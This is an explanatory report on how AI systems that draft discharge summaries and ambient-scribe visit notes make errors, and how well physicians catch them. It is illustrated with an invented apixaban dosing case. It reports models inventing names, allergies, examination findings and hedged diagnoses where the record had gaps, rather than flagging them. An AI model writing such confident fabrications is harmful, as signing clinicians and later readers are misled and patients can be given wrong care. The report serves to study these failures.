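# How AI systems that draft clinical notes should flag doubt and prompt physician review

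## What does a clinical documentation assistant do, and who checks its draft?

A clinical documentation assistant is an AI system that drafts medical notes for a clinician to review and sign. Current products use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most either condense the notes from a hospital stay into a discharge summary, which goes to the patient's next clinicians, or turn a recorded conversation between clinician and patient into a visit note. Products that do the second job are called ambient scribes. The draft enters the medical record only when a clinician signs it, and that clinician is then responsible for everything in it.

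Hospitals want these tools because writing notes takes so much of a physician's day. April Liang, a hospital physician at Stanford, estimates that one discharge summary takes 15 to 30 minutes, according to Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026). *AI Scribes in Health Care* (Leung, Coristine and Benis, 2025) describes a scheme researchers have proposed for handing the work to machines in three stages. First people write with the help of dictation and templates, then AI drafts and people edit, and finally AI handles the documentation and involves a person only for exceptions. The paper places medicine in the second stage. A draft that flagged its own doubtful lines would point the physician to exceptions, as in the third stage, but the physician would still sign everything.

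### From the source record to a signed summary

The source record, meaning the material a draft is made from, is scattered. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* lists admission notes, ward-round entries, operation notes and test results among the places a clinician has to look, and reports that about 80% of the content in electronic records is free text. A team delivers the care, but one clinician often has to compile the discharge summary. The finished summary typically holds diagnoses, a clinical summary, medications, allergies and test results. US federal rules, published online in the eCFR, require only the outcome of the stay, the "disposition" of the case (where the patient goes next) and provisions for follow-up care.

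AI tools mostly draft the hospital course, the part of a discharge summary that recounts what happened during the stay. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) tested one such tool at a Dutch academic hospital in April 2025, as they report in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*. The tool comes from Epic, a large vendor of electronic health records. For each patient, it collected demographics, the main problem, the problem list, coded events and certain types of note, and put them in date order. It then sent them to OpenAI's GPT-4o with a fixed prompt, which Epic wrote and keeps confidential. The prompt steered the model toward clinically relevant events and away from inferences that the notes do not support. The model wrote each hospital course once, usually in a single request.

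The model received laboratory values, vital signs and imaging findings only if a clinician had written them into a note. A tool built this way therefore cannot include a finding from a scan report that nobody copied into a progress note. Raters in the study saw the drafts unedited, but in routine use at the same hospital, clinicians must review and edit them.

Stanford introduced its own tool, MedAgentBrief, on a 24-bed unit in August 2025. Every morning, the 11 physicians there received an email with a new draft for each of their patients. Each draft gave one line on why the patient came in, an overview of the stay, and then a structured summary for each diagnosis. The *Anonymized sample of a MedAgentBrief-generated summary* also has a control for showing citations. Physicians could ignore the drafts. Stanford switched the tool off in April 2026, ahead of a similar one from its record vendor.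 *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) lists summarization tools from Epic, Stanford and Penn Medicine among those that health systems are now deploying.

The next step is sign-off, the review and signature that make a draft part of the medical record. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires every entry in a US hospital record to be complete, dated, timed and authenticated by the person responsible for the service. That person may not know the patient well. Liang found the Stanford drafts most helpful for complicated patients with long stays whom she had met shortly before discharge, and one draft mentioned an anemia that mattered to the patient's primary care team. But physicians also remember the least about these patients, so to check a draft properly they have to go back to the notes, which is the work the draft was supposed to save them.

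People who read a discharge summary after sign-off are usually even less able to spot an error than the physician who signed it. Subramanian and Rosner (2025), in *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, list these readers as primary care physicians, clinicians at nursing facilities, consulting physicians and, increasingly, patients. Few of those clinicians were present for the hospital stay, so they may not notice an error that the signing physician missed.

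### Notes drafted from a conversation

An ambient scribe drafts a clinical note from a recording of the visit. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, Meijer and de Jong (2026) describe how their Amsterdam clinic uses one. The cardiologist opens the patient's chart, asks for consent and taps a phone that serves as the microphone. After the visit the recording uploads, and 15 to 60 seconds later a draft note appears in the chart. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* describes a similar product in Stanford's emergency department, which fills four sections of the note (history, examination, results, and assessment and plan). A further section documents that the clinician has reviewed the text.

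Software transcribes the audio, labels who is speaking, and passes the result to a language model that writes the note. Each step works only from the output of the one before. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, traces characteristic errors to each step. A physical finding that the clinician sees but doesn't say aloud does not enter the transcript. A clinician's question can end up in the note as something the patient reported. Meijer and de Jong saw the stomach drug pantoprazole come out as *plantenzorg*, Dutch for plant care.

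Access to the chart helps with some of this. In Meijer and de Jong's example, a tool that can read the medication list can match a spoken "diuretic" to the patient's prescription for furosemide 20 mg once daily, while a standalone recorder has only the spoken word to work from. But the larger difference from a discharge summary is the reviewer's task. The person signing a visit note took part in the conversation minutes or hours earlier, whereas a discharge summary condenses many notes, a lot of them written by other people. Although a visit note is easier to check, Meijer and de Jong concluded that the quick scan they give junior doctors' notes was unsafe for AI drafts, and that they had to read every line.

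### Medication reconciliation, and an invented patient

The medication list is the part of a discharge summary that a patient will act on that same evening. To get it right, staff carry out medication reconciliation, in which they compare the drugs a patient took before the stay, the drugs given during it and the drugs planned for afterwards, and resolve any unintended differences. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Medication Reconciliation* (2019), a primer on the patient-safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), hospital clinicians may lack the full home medication list or be unaware of a recent change, and the discharge list can then omit a needed drug, duplicate one or carry the wrong dose. Pharmacy Times' *Medication Reconciliation* (2026) reports errors in roughly 36% of patients at discharge, so AI drafts enter a process that already goes wrong often. Reviews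 have found that pharmacist-led reconciliation prevents discrepancies, but according to AHRQ PSNet, reconciliation alone does not reduce readmissions.

A wrong dose is more dangerous at discharge than on the ward because the patient is monitored less afterwards. In hospital, nurses give each dose and blood tests may be done daily, but at home the patient may follow the printed list for weeks before anyone looks at it again. Anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots, are a particular worry. The Joint Commission's *Effectively Managing Medications*, a standard from the main accreditor of US hospitals, attributes their added risk to complex dosing, insufficient monitoring and patients who take them inconsistently.

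In this invented case, a 78-year-old woman who weighs 58 kg has nonvalvular atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. At home she takes the anticoagulant apixaban, 5 mg twice daily. On day 3 of a hospital stay, her creatinine, a blood marker that rises when the kidneys filter poorly, is 1.6 mg/dL, and the team cuts the apixaban to 2.5 mg twice daily. By discharge her creatinine is 1.1 mg/dL, but no note records whether she should resume the 5 mg dose. A CT report from the same stay mentions a lung nodule that needs follow-up.

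The day-3 reduction was correct according to the drug's US label. The FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for apixaban, revised in April 2025, sets the usual dose for her condition at 5 mg twice daily and reduces it to 2.5 mg twice daily for patients who meet at least two of three criteria.

| | Day 3 | Discharge |
|---|---|---|
| Age 80 or over | No (78) | No (78) |
| Weight 60 kg or less | Yes (58 kg) | Yes (58 kg) |
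| Creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more | Yes (1.6) | No (1.1) |
| Dose under the label | 2.5 mg twice daily | 5 mg twice daily |
| Dose in her record | 2.5 mg twice daily | 2.5 mg twice daily, with no decision about resuming 5 mg |

So by discharge, the label's criteria again support 5 mg. They do not fully settle the dose, because the dosing section has no rule for a creatinine that rises and then recovers, and her physician might have a reason to wait, such as a worry that her kidneys will worsen again. A dose that is too high or too low could harm her. The label includes warnings about serious and sometimes fatal bleeding on apixaban, and about clots in patients who stop it too early. Taking half the dose she needs plausibly raises her risk of clots too, though it is not the same as stopping.

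### Omission, hallucination and inaccuracy

Studies sort the errors in AI drafts into types. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) gives workable definitions of these types and real examples from drafts by GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

- An **omission** is clinically important information in the source record that the draft leaves out. One draft dropped the concern that a patient had overdosed on Tylenol.
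- A **hallucination** is a statement that nothing in the source record supports. One draft listed follow-up visits with rheumatology and neurology that the original note never mentioned.
- An **inaccuracy** has a basis in the source record but gets it wrong. One draft described a former drinker who had never smoked as a former smoker.

Williams and colleagues distinguish inaccuracies from hallucinations by checking whether the original note contains the correct value. If it does, the error is an inaccuracy. Lin and colleagues use only two categories, hallucinations and omissions, so different studies can classify the same changed dose differently. Identifying omissions also takes judgment, since someone has to decide what was important enough to include. In the Stanford pilot, physicians who commented on 100 drafts reported omissions most often and hallucinations rarely.

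For the invented patient, a draft that listed apixaban 2.5 mg *once* daily would contain an inaccuracy. "Apixaban 5 mg twice daily, resumed after kidney function recovered" would be a hallucination even if 5 mg is the right dose, because nobody recorded that decision. Leaving out the nodule would be an omission, at least if the tool received the CT report. A draft that listed 2.5 mg twice daily, copied from the last order, would match the record and pass a check for support in it. That may still be the wrong dose to send her home on, because the record contains no decision about her discharge dose.

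### Two ways a review can fail

When AI drafts the note, the clinician becomes the "final filter", a term AHRQ uses in a discussion of AI in clinical work. The discussion distinguishes two habits that can weaken the clinician's review. *Automation complacency* is poor monitoring of an automated system, especially a reliable one. After weeks of clean drafts, people stop checking carefully. *Automation bias* is relying on the output so heavily that it replaces one's own checking or judgment, and time pressure and heavy workload make it more likely.

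Complacency and automation bias can lead to the same signed error in different ways. A complacent physician skims the medication list and never takes in the apixaban line. A physician with automation bias reads the line, half remembers that the creatinine came down, and leaves 2.5 mg in place, assuming the system had grounds for it. Highlighting the dose might help the first physician catch the error. The second has already looked at the dose and would probably need to see the two creatinine values and the missing decision. Some evidence suggests that drafts shape what physicians sign. Small and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, found more confabulations (their word for made-up or garbled statements) in edited AI drafts than in edited physician drafts.

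### Doubt about the record and doubt about the diagnosis

Physicians are often unsure, and good notes record that uncertainty. Lin and colleagues include an example hospital course that gives three possible causes for a patient's symptoms: a flare of the lung disease bronchiectasis, pneumonia or a viral infection, "with the first most likely". This hedging, or wording that expresses uncertainty, belongs in the signed summary because the next physician needs to know that pneumonia is still a possibility. An assistant that shortened the sentence to "bronchiectasis flare" would introduce an error. Kuhn counts overstated certainty among the typical faults of ambient drafts.

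The doubt about apixaban is different. The physician may know exactly which dose the patient should take, but the record doesn't show that decision, so the system has no sound basis for the line it has to write. It should use a flag, which is a mark or message that directs the reviewing clinician to one doubtful or possibly missing item. The physician answers the flag before signing, and the final note states the dose without hedging. If the assistant wrote "apixaban, likely 5 mg twice daily" instead, the guess would look like clinical judgment, and once signed it would reach a pharmacist under a physician's name.

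Models have produced such hedges. In one case from Williams and colleagues, the original note gave no final diagnosis, and GPT-4 added "likely due to cyst or surgery". In another, de-identification had removed part of the note, and GPT-4 filled the gap with vertigo "likely due to a stroke". The patient had a migraine, and the reviewing physician rated that error the most dangerous in the GPT-4 drafts, at 6 on a scale that runs to 7. A reader who sees "likely" in such a draft cannot tell whether a physician weighed the evidence or the model guessed at missing information.

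Sometimes one finding raises both kinds of doubt. If the radiologist was unsure what the invented patient's nodule is, that uncertainty should go into the summary in the radiologist's own terms. Whether anyone has arranged the follow-up is a question for the physician, and it needs an answer before she goes home.

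## What do AI-drafted notes get wrong, and how often?

AI-drafted discharge summaries go wrong mostly by leaving things out. In the most careful comparison with physicians' own summaries, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo made about twice as many omissions as the physicians and somewhat more inaccuracies, but no more hallucinations. Audits of notes drafted by ambient scribes differ on how many contain an error and which kind is most common, and much of the difference probably comes from how the auditors count errors.

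### Discharge summaries and the physicians' own versions

*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2024) compared AI and physician summaries for 100 randomly chosen stays of three to six days at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), between 2019 and 2022. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the narrative part of each summary from the notes for that stay, excluding those about the discharge itself.

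Hospital physicians then checked the AI narrative and the original against the full set of notes, without being told which was which. Two physicians reviewed each stay separately, and a third reviewer merged their lists. Because they had the whole record, they could find omissions as well as the first physician's mistakes.

| Average per summary | GPT-4 Turbo | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
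| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Overall harm score (0 to 7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The difference in hallucinations is small enough to be chance, and it may make the model look slightly better than it should. A physician writing a summary sometimes knows things that nobody put in a note, and a reviewer working from the notes would have to count those as unsupported. The model had no such knowledge, so its unsupported statements can't be explained this way.

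On average, an AI error was about as dangerous as a physician error (1.35 against 1.34 on the same scale). The AI narratives scored worse overall, perhaps because they contained more errors. The average scores for both sets of narratives were below 1, the level for possible distress or inconvenience, but eleven individual errors scored 4 or more, meaning a potential for permanent harm. Six were in the AI narratives and five in the physicians', and ten of the eleven were omissions.

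Reviewers also rated the AI narratives more concise and more coherent than the physicians' narratives, but less comprehensive, and had no clear preference between the two. A physician who judges a draft by how well it reads could therefore easily overrate it.

The study left out the hardest cases by excluding stays of more than six days and stays with very long notes, the kind for which Liang found AI drafts most helpful. It also tested the narrative, so it provides little evidence about errors in a discharge medication list.

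Mehri and colleagues' April 2025 test of Epic's GPT-4o tool was larger. Two clinicians rated each of 292 pairs of summaries, again without knowing which summary was the AI's. They scored the AI summaries lower on completeness, about the same on correctness and higher on concision, and the total scores were level. The AI summaries averaged 124 words, compared with 204 for the others.

Both raters said they would trust 85.3% of the AI summaries in routine care, compared with 95.5% of the physicians', which was the clearest gap between the two. Both rejected nine AI summaries and none of the physicians'. Twenty AI summaries scored 2 or less out of 5 for completeness. Ten of those lacked the clinical course, nine lacked the management plan and five lacked medication details.

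These raters saw only the summaries, so they could notice a missing plan but not a plausible dose that was wrong. For the invented patient, they would probably have scored the hallucinated line about resuming apixaban 5 mg well on correctness. The raters identified no hallucinations, but this is weak evidence that there were none. The ratings are better evidence of how a summary looks to a primary care physician, who often has no access to the hospital record either.

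The plan may be the weaker part of a draft. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* tested drafts by a GPT model. In the second round of development, reviewers called the clinical summary complete in 37 of 39 responses and accurate in 35 of 37. They called the section on plans and requested actions complete in 31 of 39 and accurate in 29 of 39. The final test produced only nine responses per section, too few to confirm the gap.

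In *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* (Velásquez-Villegas, Alonso Solís and colleagues, 2026), ten primary care physicians rated 120 pairs of discharge reports from a Spanish hospital. Each pair had one draft by GPT-4.1 and one report by a physician. The AI drafts averaged 8.14 out of 10, and the physicians' reports averaged 7.30. The size of that lead is uncertain because the raters knew which reports came from the AI and only one person rated each pair.

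The physicians' reports were better than the AI drafts on only one of 13 items, allergies. The AI drafts tended to use stock phrases, such as "no known allergies", that left it unclear whether anyone had checked that the patient had none. Velásquez-Villegas and colleagues recommend that allergy information either come from verified fields in the record or carry an explicit flag that a physician still has to confirm it.

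### What Stanford's physicians reported

In the Stanford pilot, physicians reported errors they noticed during their normal work rather than in a rating exercise. MedAgentBrief ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from August 1 to October 11, 2025, and covered 384 discharges. The team's conference abstract, *MedAgentBrief*, reports that physicians used the draft, with edits, for 219 of them. Physicians commented on 100 summaries through a feedback form in each daily email, reporting omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%.

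TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* quotes a passage from the Stanford paper that sorts the omissions into three groups. Some drafts left out the discharge plan for a stable long-term condition. Others did not fully convey that the diagnosis was uncertain or that there were competing diagnoses. The third group of drafts mentioned the detail, but the physician thought it deserved more emphasis. Many audits wouldn't count this last group as omissions.

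The physicians rated 88 of the 100 unedited drafts as having no potential for harm and only one as likely to cause moderate harm. According to Stanford University, that draft said the patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It didn't mention that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment, or that the oral drug was meant to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. Two independent investigators later decided that the draft posed no risk, but a reader could have mistaken the oral antibiotic for the end of the treatment course, even though every statement in the draft was apparently true.

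Feedback was voluntary, and physicians gave it on 88 of the 219 drafts they used (40%) but only 12 of the 165 they didn't (7%). Physicians who didn't use a poor draft had little reason to fill in a form, so the error rates for all 384 discharges could be higher.

The physicians also reported only what they noticed. At UCSF, reviewers who had read the whole record found an average of 1.75 omissions per AI narrative. At Stanford, physicians reported at least one omission in only a quarter of drafts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer model, may well omit less, but busy physicians also miss things, and we can't tell from these two studies how much each explains the difference.

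Other users of AI summaries describe a similar pattern. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* analyses 147 sets of comments from 10 physicians on a summary tool built into the record system. Where the physicians found inaccurate content, they reported missing and confusing information more often than hallucinations. However, one summary changed "moderate" aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, to "severe", which could lead a physician to choose the wrong treatment.

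### Three scribes and the same 142 consultations

The most detailed recent audit of ambient scribes is *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). The team ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial products and collected 565 notes, most in August 2026 and the rest in June. The consultations included recorded UK primary care visits with actors as patients, simulated US clinic visits and 40 scenarios that the team wrote. The paper doesn't name the products, and the team could not find out which version of each it tested.

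AI models did most of the checking. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went through every note twelve times, looking for a particular kind of failure in each of eleven passes and for anything else in the other. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and judged 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two checking models, Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then compared each of these with the transcript and the note. They had instructions to reject a proposed error if they could defend doing so, and a third model settled disagreements.

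The final set had 618 findings, which came from 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%). Several searches could find the same mistake, so the team estimates that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors.

Some of these errors might not occur in a hospital. The products had no patient record, and they often made up the patient's name when it was inaudible or the patient's sex when nobody stated it. One note called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. Products also turned "yesterday" into a calendar date. A scribe connected to the record would usually have the patient's name and the date of the visit. Excluding the invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8%.

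Medications and allergies made up the largest group, with 111 findings from 33 consultations. One clinician told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note said "500mg up to four times daily", which is half the dose. Ibuprofen became nifedipine, a blood pressure drug nobody had mentioned, and Cetraben, a skin cream, became the antihistamine cetirizine. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. If that patient were having a heart attack, the note could lead someone to withhold aspirin.

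None of these lines would look odd to someone reading only the note, because half a dose of paracetamol is still an ordinary dose and many patients take nifedipine. Only someone who checks the transcript, or a clinician who remembers the conversation, could catch the mistakes.

Two of the products recorded findings from physical examinations that never took place. This happened in ten consultations, including telephone calls. Almost all the general practitioners in *Ambient scribe in general practice* said their scribe did not summarize the physical examination correctly, and they had to type it in themselves. Scribes in the census also recorded plans as already done. One listed an ECG as performed when the patient still had to book it, and another turned a choice between two antibiotics into two prescriptions.

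When the products lacked a name or a sex, every error that Fox and colleagues confirmed was a specific detail written where the note should have marked a gap. The team did not count how often a product did mark one, so the census shows that these scribes sometimes fail to flag what they don't know, but not how often they do flag it.

A physician on the team checked a sample of the findings and upheld 20 of 21, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12 in another. But the samples also included 13 possible errors that the checking models had rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine. Either the models were too strict, or clinicians tend to agree when someone shows them a possible error. The clinicians rejected only one of the 46 items, so the samples aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

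Fox and colleagues work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI. Composo has its own evaluation model, Composo Align, according to Maginative's *Composo Secures $2M to Help Enterprises Evaluate AI Applications*. The company stands to gain if hospitals decide that scribes need more checking. The researchers state that they used no Composo product for the measurements, and they have published their prompts and all 618 findings. They have not published the notes or identified the products, so an outsider can repeat the method but can't recheck the result for a given product.

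The 31.3% also depends on the mix of consultations. Errors appeared in 43.4% of notes from the recorded UK visits, 28.3% from the US ones and about 17% from the team's own scenarios. A hospital with different patients and its own record system should expect a different rate.

### Medication errors in user feedback

Errors also occur with real patients. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied comments that UCSF physicians sent through Abridge, a commercial scribe, between June 2024 and October 2025. Of the 390 comments related to safety, 72 (18.5%) concerned medication errors, the largest group. Physicians reported misspelled drug names, wrong doses and wrong instructions, including tapering directions that were not detailed enough to follow.

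The 18.5% figure is not the share of notes with a medication error. The data cover 50,123 visits by 470 physicians, but fewer than 1% of the visits led to a written comment. Only 55 physicians wrote any, and one of them wrote 151. Another group of comments was about missing details on sleep disorders, apparently because a single sleep specialist sent so many. The data also don't include dose errors that physicians corrected without commenting.

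So the feedback can't show how common medication errors are, but it does show that physicians encounter them in practice and consider them worth reporting. The three-product census found the same kind of error using a completely different method. In a separate survey by Dai and colleagues covering several products, some physicians praised their scribe's accuracy, while others described made-up diagnoses, examination findings and medication recommendations.

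### Why the rates differ so much

Fox and colleagues tested how much their result depended on how they counted errors. They had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes, containing 1,295 possible errors, again under a more lenient instruction. Under the strict instruction, the model was told to reject any item it could defend as paraphrase, normal documentation practice or reasonable inference, or dismiss as clinically unimportant. Under the lenient one, it was told to judge whether a reasonable reviewer would want the item corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor.

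| Reviewer and instruction | Possible errors confirmed | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model for disagreements, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

With the same notes, transcripts and model, changing the instruction raised the share of confirmed errors from 9.3% to 79.0%. A hospital could read that about a quarter of these notes contain an error or that nearly all of them do, and either statement would be correct under the instruction used. Results also differed by model. Under the strict instruction, GPT-5.5 found at least one error in twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5 did.

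A strict rule also changes which errors seem common. In the full census, the checking models confirmed 32.2% of the possible errors in doses and measured values but only 6.1% of the possible omissions. A dose can be checked against the transcript, but whether a missing fact belonged in the note is a matter of judgment, so a model told to reject anything debatable will reject most omissions.

That helps explain why audits differ so much on the share of errors that are omissions. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors in the census, which Fox and colleagues compare with three earlier audits that relied on human reviewers. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested two commercial scribes and found that omissions made up 54% of one product's errors and 83% of the other's. Anderson and colleagues (2025) found a share of 76.3% across five products. Kernberg and colleagues (2024), who gave transcripts to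 ChatGPT-4 instead of testing a scribe, found 86.3%.

The products account for some of this difference. Biro's two scribes were 29 points apart even though the same people reviewed both. But the rules for counting an omission also differed. Fox and colleagues had a model re-examine 40 omissions that the checking models had rejected, and it attributed ten of the rejections to the fact appearing elsewhere in the note. Other audits would count some of those as omissions. If the invented patient's nodule appeared in the hospital course but not in the follow-up plan, one reviewer might call the summary complete, while another might count an omission because her primary care physician would look only in the plan.

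Hallucination counts have a similar problem because reviewers disagree about whether an inference is a hallucination. Fox and colleagues report that Vachhani and colleagues (2026), a team at a documentation vendor, counted hallucinations in one set of notes in two ways. The rate fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when the team accepted clinically reasonable inferences as supported. Under a rule like that, reviewers could well accept the claim that the invented patient had resumed apixaban 5 mg.

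Error rates also depend on whether they are counted per sentence or per note. In a study that Fox and colleagues also cite, Asgari and colleagues (2025) had 50 doctors label 12,999 sentences in AI-written notes, and the doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. This figure can't be compared directly with errors in 31.3% of notes, because a small rate per sentence can still mean a mistake in a large share of notes. If each note had 30 sentences, and each sentence independently had a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, about 36% of notes would contain at least one. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true share would be lower.

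Results can agree more closely when studies count the same unit. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), a pilot at UC Davis, found omissions in 18% of notes, and the census found them in 15.4%. The agreement could be a coincidence, since physicians rated their own notes in the pilot and AI models checked the notes in the census. A recent systematic review, *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, found that studies in the field used incompatible denominators, tasks and comparisons, and concluded that the evidence could not support a general claim of safety.

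### Errors in physicians' notes

An error rate for AI drafts means little without the rate for the notes they replace, and the census has no physician-written notes. In studies that compare the two, physicians' notes are usually more accurate, but they contain errors too. Palm and colleagues (2025), all of whom have ties to the vendor of the AI scribe they evaluated, reported hallucinations in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits, according to Fox and colleagues. Fox and colleagues also cite Reddy and colleagues (2026), who tested eleven AI scribes and eighteen human note-takers on five standard primary care cases. Raters who did not know the source preferred the human notes on every measure of quality.

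*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, from 2024, also found that AI notes scored lower than physicians' notes. They averaged 4.52 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 4.90 for physicians' notes, and 4.06 for patient safety, compared with 4.50. The evidence on overall quality is less clear. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* reports that NYU physicians who had to edit hospital courses to meet a set standard changed less of the AI text than of the physicians' text.

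Physicians also write down wrong decisions. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a review of 1,469 records that clinicians wrote in African primary care. Reviewers had safety concerns about 547 of them (37%). The most common concern was an unsuitable medication, and in 61 records the concern was an incorrect or unsafe dose. These reviewers judged the care, whereas most audits of AI drafts check only whether the draft matches its source.

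## How well do clinicians catch errors before they sign?

Physicians miss many errors in AI drafts, at least in experiments. In the experiment that comes closest to signing a note, at least 65% of physicians missed each planted error. But those drafts were messages to patients, and no study seems to have measured what share of errors physicians catch in the AI-drafted notes they sign every day. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) point out in *From authoring to editing* that review protects patients only if physicians can find the errors and actually do the review. They write that studies of ambient scribes have mostly measured time and workload instead. The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from how long clinicians spend on drafts, what they change and what is still wrong afterwards.

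### Why a reliable draft is hard to check

A physician who has signed thirty drafts in a row without finding a mistake has little reason to expect one in the next. Complacency therefore tends to grow as a system gets more reliable, so a better model could make fewer errors while physicians miss a larger share of them. Fewer patients could still be at risk overall. Suppose 30 drafts in 100 contain an error and physicians catch 60% of those errors, so they sign 12 faulty notes. If a better model produced only 10 faulty drafts and physicians caught 30% of them, they would sign 7. Review would protect patients much less, however, because physicians would catch only 3 faulty drafts instead of 18.

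Fluent prose also makes errors harder to catch, because readers often take clumsy writing as a sign of carelessness, and AI drafts are rarely clumsy. Fox and colleagues think the fluent errors in their audit are the easiest to miss. For example, a calendar date that an AI scribe has made up looks like careful record-keeping. They infer this from the form of the errors, since the audit did not measure what clinicians catch.

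Clinicians also have little time to review notes. AHRQ points out that hospitals introduce AI tools to lighten clinicians' work, but clinicians may have to review less carefully to get that benefit. Those who save the most time may also be the least equipped to check the notes. Raka and colleagues cite a study of 8,581 clinicians at five academic health centers, in which clinicians who adopted a scribe saved an average of 13 minutes per eight hours of scheduled time, but resident physicians, who are still in training, saved 94 minutes.

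Editing also relies less on a physician's memory than writing does. To write a follow-up plan for the invented patient, a physician has to consider what she will need after discharge, which may lead them to the CT report and the nodule. A physician editing a finished plan checks whether each line is right, and leaving out the nodule doesn't make any line wrong. *AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) likewise says that omissions are hard to detect because nothing in the note shows them. This matters most for discharge summaries, where omissions are the most common error.

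### Planted errors in messages and diagnoses

In a simulation separate from their audit of two scribes, Biro and colleagues asked 20 practicing primary care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' questions, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Four of the drafts contained a significant error. One had a typo in a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

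Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only one physician caught all four. Five noticed the problem with the child's diagnosis. In a survey after the task, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts without any edits. At least 65% missed each error, so at least a fifth must have edited the draft but left the error in. An edit therefore doesn't show that the physician checked the part that mattered.

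Some of these physicians might have missed the ketoacidosis without any draft, so the study measures how often errors got through, not how much the drafts contributed. More than one draft in five had an error, and physicians still missed most of them. If complacency grows as errors become rarer, physicians might miss a larger share of errors with a more reliable tool. But a physician who signs a visit note has just seen the patient and may remember what was said.

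A randomized trial in Pakistan comes closer to isolating the effect of wrong AI output, although it studied diagnosis rather than notes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult or ignore suggestions from GPT-4o. One group saw the suggestions unchanged, while the other saw suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

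About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians who received the unchanged suggestions averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The first group ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. Only half the cases in the second group had bad advice, so the drop in scores on those cases was probably larger than the average.

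The training didn't prevent the harm, but every participant had it, so we can't tell from the trial whether it helped. It is also unclear how well the result applies to documentation. Checking a dose is easier than making a diagnosis because the physician can often look up the answer. But a physician signing the day's last note may only want to finish, and so may think less carefully than one who has been asked to work through a case.

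What physicians see beside the AI's answer also affects how much they over-rely on it. The trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them deliberately wrong. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, to warn them selectively, a rating for each suggestion that the researchers derived from three other models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9 points, and this trial also concerned diagnosis.

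Wrong suggestions can mislead clinicians even when they don't come as fluent text. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Beside each image they saw a suggested rating of how suspicious it was, which they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

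A category misled these readers even though no persuasive prose came with it. The review calls it plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

### Three minutes to edit a hospital course

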